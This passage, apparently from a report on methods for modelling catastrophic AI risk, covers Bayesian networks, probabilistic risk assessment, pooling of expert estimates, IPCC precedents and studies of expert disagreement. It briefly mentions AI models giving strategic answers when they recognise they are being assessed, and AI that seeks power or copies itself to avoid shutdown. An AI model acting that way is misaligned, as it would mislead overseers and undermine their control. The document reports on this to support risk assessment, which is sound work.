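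Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The humans disagreed widely, and one gave a figure for attacks with AI that was only a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts sometimes made the mistake of predicting less harm from an AI model that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this may only be because all five were the same AI model given different descriptions, so their opinions were not independent.

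A workshop of 22 specialists discussed the problem of relying on AI systems to estimate the danger of similar systems, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls "epistemic circularity". As AI models get better at recognising when someone is assessing them, their answers could become biased or even strategic. Participants still wanted to test the approach, because few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well.

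One practical advantage of simulated experts is that they could answer hundreds of the test questions that Cooke's classical model uses to score experts. The organisers would have to choose questions whose answers became known only after the AI model was trained, since the answers might otherwise be in its training data. Good scores would justify using simulated experts for similar questions, but they would not rule out strategic answers about the AI model's own risks.

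### When steps depend on each other

Suppose an attack has four stages, each with a 50% chance of success. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that an attacker who manages one stage manages them all, the probability is 50%, which is eight times as high even though the estimate for each stage is the same.

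The correct rule covers both cases:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

The probability for each stage must assume that all earlier stages succeeded. If success is perfectly correlated across stages, the last three probabilities are 100%. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues asked experts to assume that the previous stage had succeeded, which deals with part of the problem. But experts may find it hard to adjust fully for what an earlier success implies about an attacker's skill.

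The factors outside the chain also depend on one another. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals will try them, but the SaferAI models leave this link out. Including every link soon becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. Five factors have ten possible pairs and ten factors have 45, and modellers rarely have data on how even one pair varies together.

A Bayesian network represents such links more compactly. It is a diagram in which each node is a variable with several possible states, and an arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second's states. SaferAI uses a simple Bayesian network to combine its estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes larger networks that also include defences and the wider environment.

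In the four-stage example, one extra node can represent the attacker's AI model, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each stage succeeds 80% of the time with a strong model and 20% with a weak one, so each stage still has a 50% chance overall. The probability of completing all four stages is 0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴, or about 21%.

Defenders can also use the network to update their estimates when new evidence arrives. If they see the first stage succeed, the probability that the attacker has a strong model rises from 50% to 80%. The chance that the remaining three stages succeed is then 0.8 × 0.8³ + 0.2 × 0.2³, or 41%. A model that treated the stages as independent would still give 12.5%, and defenders who relied on it might react too slowly.

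Modellers can combine experts' estimates with data in a similar way. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of AI-written phishing messages will get past a certain filter, and the modellers give this opinion the same weight as ten observations. If 12 out of 20 messages then get through in a test, the new estimate is (3 + 12) / (10 + 20), or 50%. The choice of weight is a judgement. If the modellers gave the opinion the same weight as 100 observations, the new estimate would be only 35%.

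Jackson and colleagues want to use such networks to set thresholds at which a company must delay or restrict an AI model. Many companies define their thresholds with phrases such as "meaningful" or "significant" help to attackers, but some have used numbers. For example, a 2023 draft from OpenAI would have rated a model high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on important cyber tasks, but the company later dropped that test. In a network, the final node could have states from "low" to "intolerable", and the company would have to act if the probability of "intolerable" exceeded an agreed limit. That limit depends on how much risk a society will accept, so statistics cannot determine it.

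The approach has two technical drawbacks. An ordinary Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. The number of probabilities it needs also grows very quickly as a node gains parents. A node with four states and three parents, each also with four states, requires 192 separate probabilities, and a fourth parent raises that to 768. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with phishing but do not offer a definitive threshold. They expect the first practical networks to be small and answer narrow questions.

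### A method from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers faced a similar shortage of accidents to learn from. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure from the probabilities of smaller failures. Engineers draw an event tree forwards from an initial fault, branching at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. They draw a fault tree backwards from the disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

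Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and the operators fail to correct the problem one time in ten. Multiplying these gives one accident in a million years. That figure holds only if no single event can cause two of the failures, but an earthquake might both break the pipe and disable the pump. Engineers can test thousands of pumps, though, so at least the individual figures are well supported.

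Modern AI has no separate parts with known failure rates, and each update can change a system's behaviour. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) therefore starts from a list of characteristics instead of components. The list covers a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its access to tools and surroundings, and the parts of society it could affect.

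Assessors take each characteristic in turn, imagine it is as strong as it could plausibly be, hold the others constant, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from a system that does something too well and from one that makes mistakes. Then they trace each danger forwards to its effects on society, and possible disasters backwards to the characteristics that could cause them. Working in both directions helps them notice routes to harm that they would have missed by working in only one.

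For each route, they place severity and likelihood in broad bands that span orders of magnitude. Murray and colleagues summarise the suggested formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

If these probabilities are 90%, 5% and 2%, the result is 0.09%. An assessor might report this as a band from 0.01% to 0.1%. If misuse and harm were each three times as likely, the result would be 0.81%, in the next band. For estimates like these, reporting a broad band is more honest than reporting a two-digit figure, but a small change in one estimate can still move a result near a boundary into a different band.

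Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth because they consider "a mediocre answer to the right question" more useful than a precise answer to the wrong one. SaferAI's method gives much more detail about a few types of attack, most of them similar to past ones, but could miss an unfamiliar danger completely. Assessors could use the broad method to find the most serious routes to harm and the detailed one to study those further.

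### Chains of argument and an economic model

Modellers have hardly any past cases of losing control over AI, or even of the individual steps that would lead to it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith dealt with this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by dividing an argument into claims and giving each a probability. He considered whether AI systems that seek power against human intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

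| Claim, assuming that the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do very great damage | 65% |
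| They permanently take power from almost all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and reviewers' totals ranged from well under 1% to more than 75%. Small changes compound when the probabilities are multiplied, so raising each of the first five by ten percentage points increases the total from 5% to 12%.

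Some critics think that long chains of claims produce totals that are too low. People have difficulty imagining a world in which the first four claims have come true, so they may judge the fifth as if it applied to today's world. For example, someone who doubts that companies would release unsafe AI should, on the assumption that companies have done so, become much less confident in society's ability to respond. A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's total leaves out people using AI to make weapons, so it is not an estimate of all AI risk. Even so, a chain lets two people with totals of 1% and 30% find the claim on which they differ most.

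The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project replaced the single chain with a network. In a 2022 report, Clarke, Cottier and colleagues mapped the main hypotheses in the debate and their connections, including how quickly AI might improve and whether developers would notice dangerous goals in time. They built the map in software that can accept probabilities, but the report mainly describes how the arguments fit together. The missing numbers limit its use for policy. They may be missing because a network with dozens of nodes needs hundreds of probabilities that nobody has good grounds to give.

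Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) covers the economy rather than a particular harm, and is a counterpart to the integrated assessment models that climate researchers use to calculate emissions. In GATE, investment pays for computing power, which becomes more effective as chips and algorithms improve. More effective computing power allows AI to automate a larger share of the economy's tasks, which increases output. Part of the extra output is reinvested.

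GATE can represent this loop because it calculates the economy's path over time, which an ordinary Bayesian network does not. Users can change assumptions, such as how much computing power full automation would take, and compare the results. The model assumes that investment follows the path a far-sighted planner would choose, but real investors may be too cautious, too enthusiastic or short of electricity. It also does not estimate how likely AI is to cause a disaster. In risk assessment, it would probably be most useful for supplying consistent paths for investment and automation, which other researchers could use as inputs to models of harm.

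### Checking a model without a catastrophe

An insurer can compare a flood model with decades of flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that AI risk modellers cannot do the same, because the catastrophes they want to prevent have not happened. Several members of the Jackson team helped to develop the SaferAI models or the proposed Bayesian networks, so they have met these problems in their own work.

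Nine scenarios cover only a small part of all possible cyberattacks, so workshop participants suggested treating the totals from such models as lower bounds. A government can use a lower bound to show that a risk is large enough to act on, but not to show that an AI model is safe. The totals may not even be lower bounds, because the estimates for the included scenarios could be too high, and nobody has been able to check whether they are.

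Most of the models are also static. They describe one type of attack against one level of defence, while real attackers and defenders change their methods within months. Modellers could include these changes, but each would require more estimates. The workshop's participants generally preferred to update the models when something important changes, such as the release of a much stronger AI system, rather than only on a fixed schedule. To make this practical, modellers would record the evidence for each assumption so that they could quickly find the ones that no longer hold.

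Modellers can partly test a model by changing its inputs. If doubling an estimate barely changes the result, an error in that estimate matters little. If a small change to an estimate reverses the conclusion, researchers know that they need better evidence for it. Such tests can show that a model is fragile, but a stable model may still be wrong because it leaves out an important cause. This is one reason the workshop's participants favoured using several models with different structures.

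Some predictions can be proved wrong within a few years. Murray and colleagues describe a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If consistent yearly statistics show no rise, the modellers need to review their estimates. Sherwood and colleagues similarly calculated what thermometer records and evidence from ancient climates should show under each possible climate sensitivity. AI researchers could calculate the number, kinds and targets of attacks they would expect if AI had doubled attackers' success. Most current AI risk studies report only the harm, without such intermediate predictions.

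### A trial with 153 novices

Experiments can test a single step directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models from mid-2025 completed the whole set, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

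Suppose a panel had been asked before the trial how much AI would multiply novices' success, and had given a 20% probability to no effect, 40% to a doubling and 40% to a tripling, for an average multiplier of 2.2. The trial's result is about 2.6 times as probable if AI has no effect as if it doubles success, and about seven times as probable if AI has no effect as if it triples success. (Each comparison uses the success rate without AI that best fits the data.) By Bayes' rule, the probability of no effect rises from 20% to 49%, the probability of a tripling falls from 40% to 14%, and the average multiplier falls to about 1.6.

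The trial therefore changes the estimate a good deal but leaves it uncertain, because only nine people completed the whole set of tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI either slightly hindering people or helping them substantially.

The result is also a reason to be cautious about predicting real-world effects from benchmarks. An expert who knew only that AI had matched top virologists on a written test might have expected it to help novices a great deal in the laboratory. In SaferAI's method, experts make the same kind of inference, from benchmark tasks to real-world success, and no trial has yet checked it for most steps.

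The multiplier applies to novices, to these tasks and to the AI models of mid-2025. Today's models are much stronger, and the trial cannot show how much more they would help. It also does not measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do. Repeating the trial with each new generation of AI would give modellers a series of measurements for one step and let them see whether higher benchmark scores lead to more success in the laboratory.

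## Representing disagreement and deciding under it

Suppose three experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 50%. The median is 1% and the arithmetic mean is 17%. Another common summary, the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 2%. A government that acts on any risk above 5% would act if it used the arithmetic mean, but not if it used either of the others.

### What each summary assumes

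The arithmetic mean is suitable when one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. The 50% estimate accounts for nearly all of the 17% mean. If the lowest estimate were one in a million instead of 0.1%, the mean would barely change.

The median is the middle answer, so it stays at 1% whether the highest answer is 2% or 99%. This protects the result against a careless answer, but it also loses the insight of an expert who has noticed something the others missed.

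To find the geometric mean of the odds, an analyst converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p). The three odds are about 0.001, 0.0101 and 1. Their product is 0.0000101, and the cube root of that is 0.0216. Converting back to a probability gives 0.0216 / 1.0216, or 2.1%. Statisticians call this method logarithmic pooling.

The main advantage of logarithmic pooling appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose all three experts agree that a test result is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each expert's odds triple, and so do the pooled odds. The pooled probability rises to 6.1% whether the analyst updates before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 26%, while averaging first gives 38%. The drawback of logarithmic pooling is that one very confident sceptic can pull the result close to zero. If the lowest estimate were one in a million,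 the pooled probability before the test result would fall from 2.1% to 0.2%, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero.

All three summaries give a result between the lowest and highest answers, but the right answer can lie outside that range if the experts have separate evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of two experts who put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they started from even odds and each then found independent evidence against a catastrophe, combining their views with Bayes' rule gives 4.2%, lower than either estimate. If they had read the same articles and judged them differently, logarithmic pooling would give about 17%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) discusses matching such rules to situations and stakes.

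Morgan prefers to show each expert's estimate separately, which avoids having to choose a pooling rule. None of the three experts believes the pooled figure of 17%, and a reader would learn more from the reasons of the expert who says 50%. Pooling makes more sense when experts share a model but disagree about its inputs, or when a further calculation needs a single number. Even then, organisers can publish the results under several pooling rules, which takes a few minutes and shows whether the choice of rule matters.

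### From one model, one vote to weighting by evidence

Climate scientists have the same problem with computer models. For years the IPCC's main temperature projections gave one vote to each model in an ensemble, a set of models run on the same question. But modelling groups share code, so two votes may come from nearly the same model. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sets out the condition that a good pooling rule should give the same result when one participant is split into identical copies that share its weight. Giving each model one vote fails this condition because every copy gets a full vote instead of a share of the original's.

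The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report allowed for errors that the models had in common. It rated the range covering the middle 90% of the models' results as only "likely" (at least a 66% probability).

Weighting every model equally became harder to defend with the next generation of models. Their climate sensitivities ranged from about 1.8°C to 5.6°C, and several of the most sensitive models simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers had recorded. The Sixth Assessment therefore combined the models' projections with observed warming and its own estimate of climate sensitivity.

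In an invented example, five models project warming of 2.5°C, 2.7°C, 3.0°C, 4.5°C and 5.0°C, for an average of 3.5°C. If the last two fit past temperatures badly and each get a fifth of the weight given to the others, the average falls to 3.0°C. Researchers can still use the two hotter models to study what happens to rainfall or crops at a given level of warming, since that depends less on how soon a model reaches that level.

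### How the IPCC presented the ice it did not understand

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. The range left out future rapid changes in ice flow because the authors thought the literature gave no basis for estimating them. They said so in the text, and added that the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 cm if ice flow increased in line with temperature. But the table gave the top of the range as 59 cm, down from 88 cm in the 2001 report, so a planner who compared only the tables could conclude that the danger had shrunk.

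The Sixth Assessment dealt with the same gap in knowledge differently. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100, based on processes assessed with at least medium confidence. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), written mostly by people who had worked on IPCC reports, this high-end case came with a storyline that named the processes behind it, including the early break-up of floating ice shelves and the collapse of ice cliffs around Antarctica. The Sixth Assessment included the case in its main figures and in the Summary for Policymakers.

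They also gave the range of dates by which the sea might reach a particular level, reversing the usual question of how high it might be by a particular date. An engineer whose barrier fails at one metre can use such dates directly. The IPCC's working group on impacts then used the high-end case to test whether plans for coastal defence would still work.

Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues use the 2007 episode as one of their cases in *Discerning Experts* (2019), a study of scientific assessments of acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They argue that authors who feel they must reach consensus tend to settle on what everyone can accept, which often leads them to understate a danger. The report then omits disagreement about the worst outcomes, even though that disagreement is what a cautious government most needs to know about.

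Defenders of consensus reply that governments listen to the IPCC because its authors agree, and that weakly supported claims can do lasting damage. The 2007 assessment also erred in the opposite direction, stating that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The error embarrassed the IPCC, which disowned the statement in 2010. It came from poor checking, so it doesn't refute Oppenheimer and colleagues, but it does show the harm that including a dramatic claim can do. The later sea-level format largely meets both concerns, because authors can give an agreed range and still report what they can't agree on. But it gives readers a figure of 2 metres with no probability, and some will treat that figure as a forecast, as some did with RCP8.5.

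### What sceptics and worried experts disagree about

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why informed people differ so much about AI. The project used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned experts.

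Participants estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They debated online and in moderated video calls over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
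|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public were increasingly responding to AI, so the sceptics' arguments contributed little to the small convergence. The median of all 22 final answers is 2.2% and the mean is about 12%, but neither figure is very informative, because the organisers chose equal numbers from two opposed camps. A few more sceptics would have lowered both.

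Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years explain little of it either. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

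The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests why that number is so small. If two people expected the answer to one question to bring them much closer, they would probably disagree less already. The groups also looked for different evidence. Sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking or new lethal technologies, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

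Much of the disagreement concerned the longer term. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics gave a 30% probability to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. The groups' disagreement about this century went beyond whether a few people would survive. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%.

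Rosenberg and colleagues also found a difference in outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary replied that this may have little to do with temperament, because people who predict a break with the past have to explain how it would happen, while their opponents can point to the record. Another answered that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, and that the failure of the argument for AI risk to persuade good forecasters is strong evidence against it. That evidence is weaker now, because superforecasters went on to underestimate AI progress more than AI experts did, though they could still be right about how dangerous AI is.

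### Better questions and better-informed experts

In *Conditional Trees*, a related project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for more informative forecasting questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their extinction estimates if it did or didn't happen. A question scores well only if the event has a reasonable chance of happening and would lead to a large revision.

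The most informative new question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3% on a scale where 100% means as informative as learning whether extinction will happen. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. For events due by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, though the exact ratio is uncertain because there were only eight forecasters. The scores also reflect how forecasters expect to change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues would like to compare this with how the forecasters actually change their minds in 2030.

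Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagreed. Their answers formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think its operators could always turn it off. Those in the other saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. Despite this split, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

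The least concerned experts knew the least about safety research. About "instrumental convergence", 63% of the sample knew only the name or nothing at all. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources. Field concludes that explaining such concepts should come first. But people who worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so their concern may have come before their knowledge. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The 2023 sceptics had studied the arguments for weeks and hardly changed their views. Lack of knowledge may therefore explain some of the doubt among AI researchers in general, but not that of people who know the debate well.

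*Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies the premises in arguments about existential risk from AI and traces disagreements back to their roots. Causal claims made up 40% of the roots but 29% of all premises, and forecasts made up 26% of the roots but 11% of all premises. Plain factual claims made up 19% of the roots but 39% of all premises. This suggests that experiments testing disputed causal claims, such as whether training a system to complete long tasks also makes it resist correction, will settle more disagreements than additional facts about today's AI.

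Evidence alone can't settle some disagreements. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed about who is most exposed to each risk, which better data could resolve. The experts also disagreed about who should be responsible for preventing each risk, which depends partly on how people think blame should be shared along a supply chain. Their central estimates of severity were similar, and they disagreed mainly about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues propose adversarial collaboration for disagreements that their method did not resolve. The 2023 experiment suggests that this would do more to explain those disagreements than to reduce them.

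### How AI assessments record dissent

The United Nations panel's preliminary report states that no member is expected to endorse every point. Because this disclaimer covers the whole text, a reader can't tell whether one member or 15 had doubts about the warning of catastrophic outcomes.

The International AI Safety Report describes competing views without giving the number of contributors who hold each one. An earlier edition also recorded agreement on how to frame a question whose answer experts dispute. Bommasani quotes its finding that "high-level consensus has emerged" on judging openly released AI by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do. Experts still disagree about how large that risk is. Bommasani uses this example to answer those who think the field is too divided for any consensus.

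Risk modellers have gone further in recording individual views. In the elicitation method that Murray and colleagues use, experts write down their reasons and don't have to agree, even after discussing the estimates on which they differ most. Jackson and colleagues observe that studies of catastrophic AI risk usually express such disputes through narrative or several scenarios, and rarely through explicit probabilities. An assessment panel could publish both an agreed text and explicit probabilities. Each of its 40 members could privately give a probability range for a well-defined event, and the report could print all 40 ranges beside the text. This would record the views even of members who had accepted the wording for the sake of consensus.

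### Where the published estimates clash

| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (AI experts), 0.4% (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or a similarly severe loss of power | 5% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% (concerned), 0.12% (sceptics) |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |
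| LEAP, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% without new safeguards |

Several of these estimates differ without conflicting, because a million deaths should be far more probable than extinction and Carlsmith considered only one route to disaster. The estimates in the first and third rows do conflict. They concern nearly the same event and the same period, but one group of experts gave an estimate almost seven times the other's. The organisers of the second study sought experts they expected to give more than 10%, so the difference mostly reflects whom they invited.

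The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biosecurity forecast and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also seem to conflict. The forecast was for a fivefold rise in the yearly risk of a large epidemic, but in the trial AI multiplied novices' success on a typical task by only about 1.4.

The forecast and the trial can both be right if an attack has several stages. Multiplying the chance of success by 1.5 at each of four stages raises the overall chance about fivefold, and a factor of 1.4 raises it 3.8-fold. But AI did not help more novices finish the whole set of tasks, which is weak evidence against such compounding. Without an explicit model of the stages, nobody can say whether the two results conflict.

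Risk models can also show which disagreements matter most. In the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, experts disagreed much more about how AI would change quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about how it would change probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the formula multiplies these factors, so a tenfold disagreement about the number of attackers produces a tenfold disagreement about the harm.

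### Giving a range instead of a number

Statisticians call a range of probabilities, like those the tipping-point experts gave, an imprecise or interval probability. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, explain it with coin tosses. Someone who puts the chance of an error at 25% to 50% considers it at least as likely as getting two heads in two tosses and at most as likely as getting heads in one. The paper recommends stating, along with the range, how strong the knowledge behind it is.

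A range of probability estimates is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion loss. It pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 2%, since half of 2% of $100 billion is $1 billion. If experts give ranges from 5% to 30%, the government should pay, and its advisers don't need to agree on an exact figure. If the ranges run from 0.5% to 30%, the answer depends on the true probability. No statistical rule settles whether the government should then pay for protection it may not need, accept the risk, or spend time on more research.

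Lohn proposes a different representation, based on a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1970s. An expert divides 100% into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. "Belief" is the evidence for a catastrophe, and "plausibility" is that evidence plus ignorance. For example, suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Their belief in rolling a star is one in six, and its plausibility is four in six, because all three unseen sides might have stars.

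With this method, Lohn shows that the two groups in the 2023 study could even agree on the evidence for a catastrophe. Suppose both assign it 0.05%. The sceptics assign 49.95% to evidence against a catastrophe and 50% to ignorance, while the concerned group assigns 0.15% and 99.8%. If probability is the evidence for divided by the total evidence for and against, the sceptics get 0.1% and the concerned group gets 25%. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much is unknown. Nobody asked the real groups the extra questions, so it is unknown whether this describes them.

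Combining experts' estimates is a problem for this method too. If the experts at 15% and 20% report no ignorance, one standard rule gives a belief and a plausibility that are both 4.2%. Another rule counts their conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Experts also have less practice with these quantities than with probabilities. And a plausibility close to 100% may only mean that people know very little. Lohn expects such high figures to motivate stronger policies, but a government that responded to plausibility alone would have to treat every poorly studied danger as an emergency. Asking experts separately about the evidence on each side is still worthwhile, and doesn't require adopting the rest of the theory.

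### Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

Robust decision making is meant to help people agree on a policy even if they never agree on what will happen. Analysts start with a proposed policy, run a model under thousands of combinations of assumptions to find the conditions in which the policy misses its goals, and then revise it. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used this method to plan for water shortages in the Colorado River basin.

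One simple way to compare policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available one in the same scenario. In the invented example below, each cell gives the total cost of a policy in billions of dollars, including lost benefits and damage, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow progress | Rapid progress, AI easy to control | Rapid progress, AI hard to control | Largest regret |
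|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 (0) | 10 (0) | 100 (80) | 80 |
| Compulsory testing, with limits if a model fails | 5 (5) | 15 (5) | 30 (10) | 10 |
| Strict limits now | 20 (20) | 50 (40) | 20 (0) | 40 |

Testing has by far the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best policy in any of the three scenarios. This calculation requires no probability estimates.

Critics object that the choice of scenarios hides judgments about probability. If the analyst leaves out the last scenario, having no new rules is the best policy in every remaining one. If the analyst keeps it and makes all its costs 100 times as large, the maximum regret for testing becomes $1,000 billion and strict limits become the preferred policy, even if that scenario has a one-in-a-million chance of coming true. Including a scenario means judging it likely enough to matter, and climate modellers made the same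 kind of judgment when they dropped SSP5-8.5.

The objection is correct, but it applies mainly to analysts who stop at the regret table. As *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* explains, they can add probabilities at the end, when officials are ready to choose between the remaining options. In the original table, testing has a lower expected cost than no new rules if the chance of the last scenario is above 6.7%. If the other two scenarios are equally likely, testing also beats strict limits until that chance reaches 71%. People who put the chance at 10% and at 50% can therefore both support testing. If costs in the last scenario were 100 times as large, the lower threshold would fall to 0.07%. This may be why one of the 2023 sceptics saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying.

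Analysts using robust methods also search a large set of simulated futures for the scenarios that matter, so the choice depends less on their taste than if they picked three by hand. The search will still miss any danger that the model leaves out.

A harder problem is that the table expresses every loss in dollars. When IPCC economists tried in the 1990s to compare the damage from climate change with the cost of preventing it, they could not agree on how to value lives in rich and poor countries or how much weight to give the future. Governments and authors concluded that the IPCC could not, for the time being, do a global cost-benefit analysis objectively. An AI assessment could avoid this dispute by reporting deaths, money and political freedom in separate tables. If one policy does well in all of them, policymakers can choose it without putting a dollar value on lives or elections.

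The testing policy in the example is adaptive because it specifies in advance what would lead to stricter limits. Dutch and New Zealand flood planners similarly take a first step now, monitor the sea or the rivers, and switch to a stronger measure when a threshold approaches. The trigger has to come early enough for the next measure to be ready. If a government needs a year to bring limits into force and the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, that length will double three times before the limits apply, so the government has to set its trigger at an eighth of the level it wants to avoid.

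## Where the analogy fails and where it holds

Climate scientists can rely on tested physics, public measurements and more than a century of observed warming. AI risk assessors have much less to rely on, and the people and systems they study can react to the assessment. If these differences are large enough, scenarios and expert panels would make guesses about AI look scientific without making them more accurate.

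### Probabilities without a theory

Climate models calculate warming from laws, such as the conservation of energy, that physicists tested long before anyone used them to study the climate. No comparable theory lets researchers calculate the chance of a catastrophe from an AI system's abilities. For this reason, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

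In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways. One is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which group of drivers it uses for comparison, but that variation is small enough for the business to work. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

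Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have records of thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often a giant asteroid should strike. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. An AI catastrophe depends on technology and politics, and nobody has a model of those that deserves similar trust.

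That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

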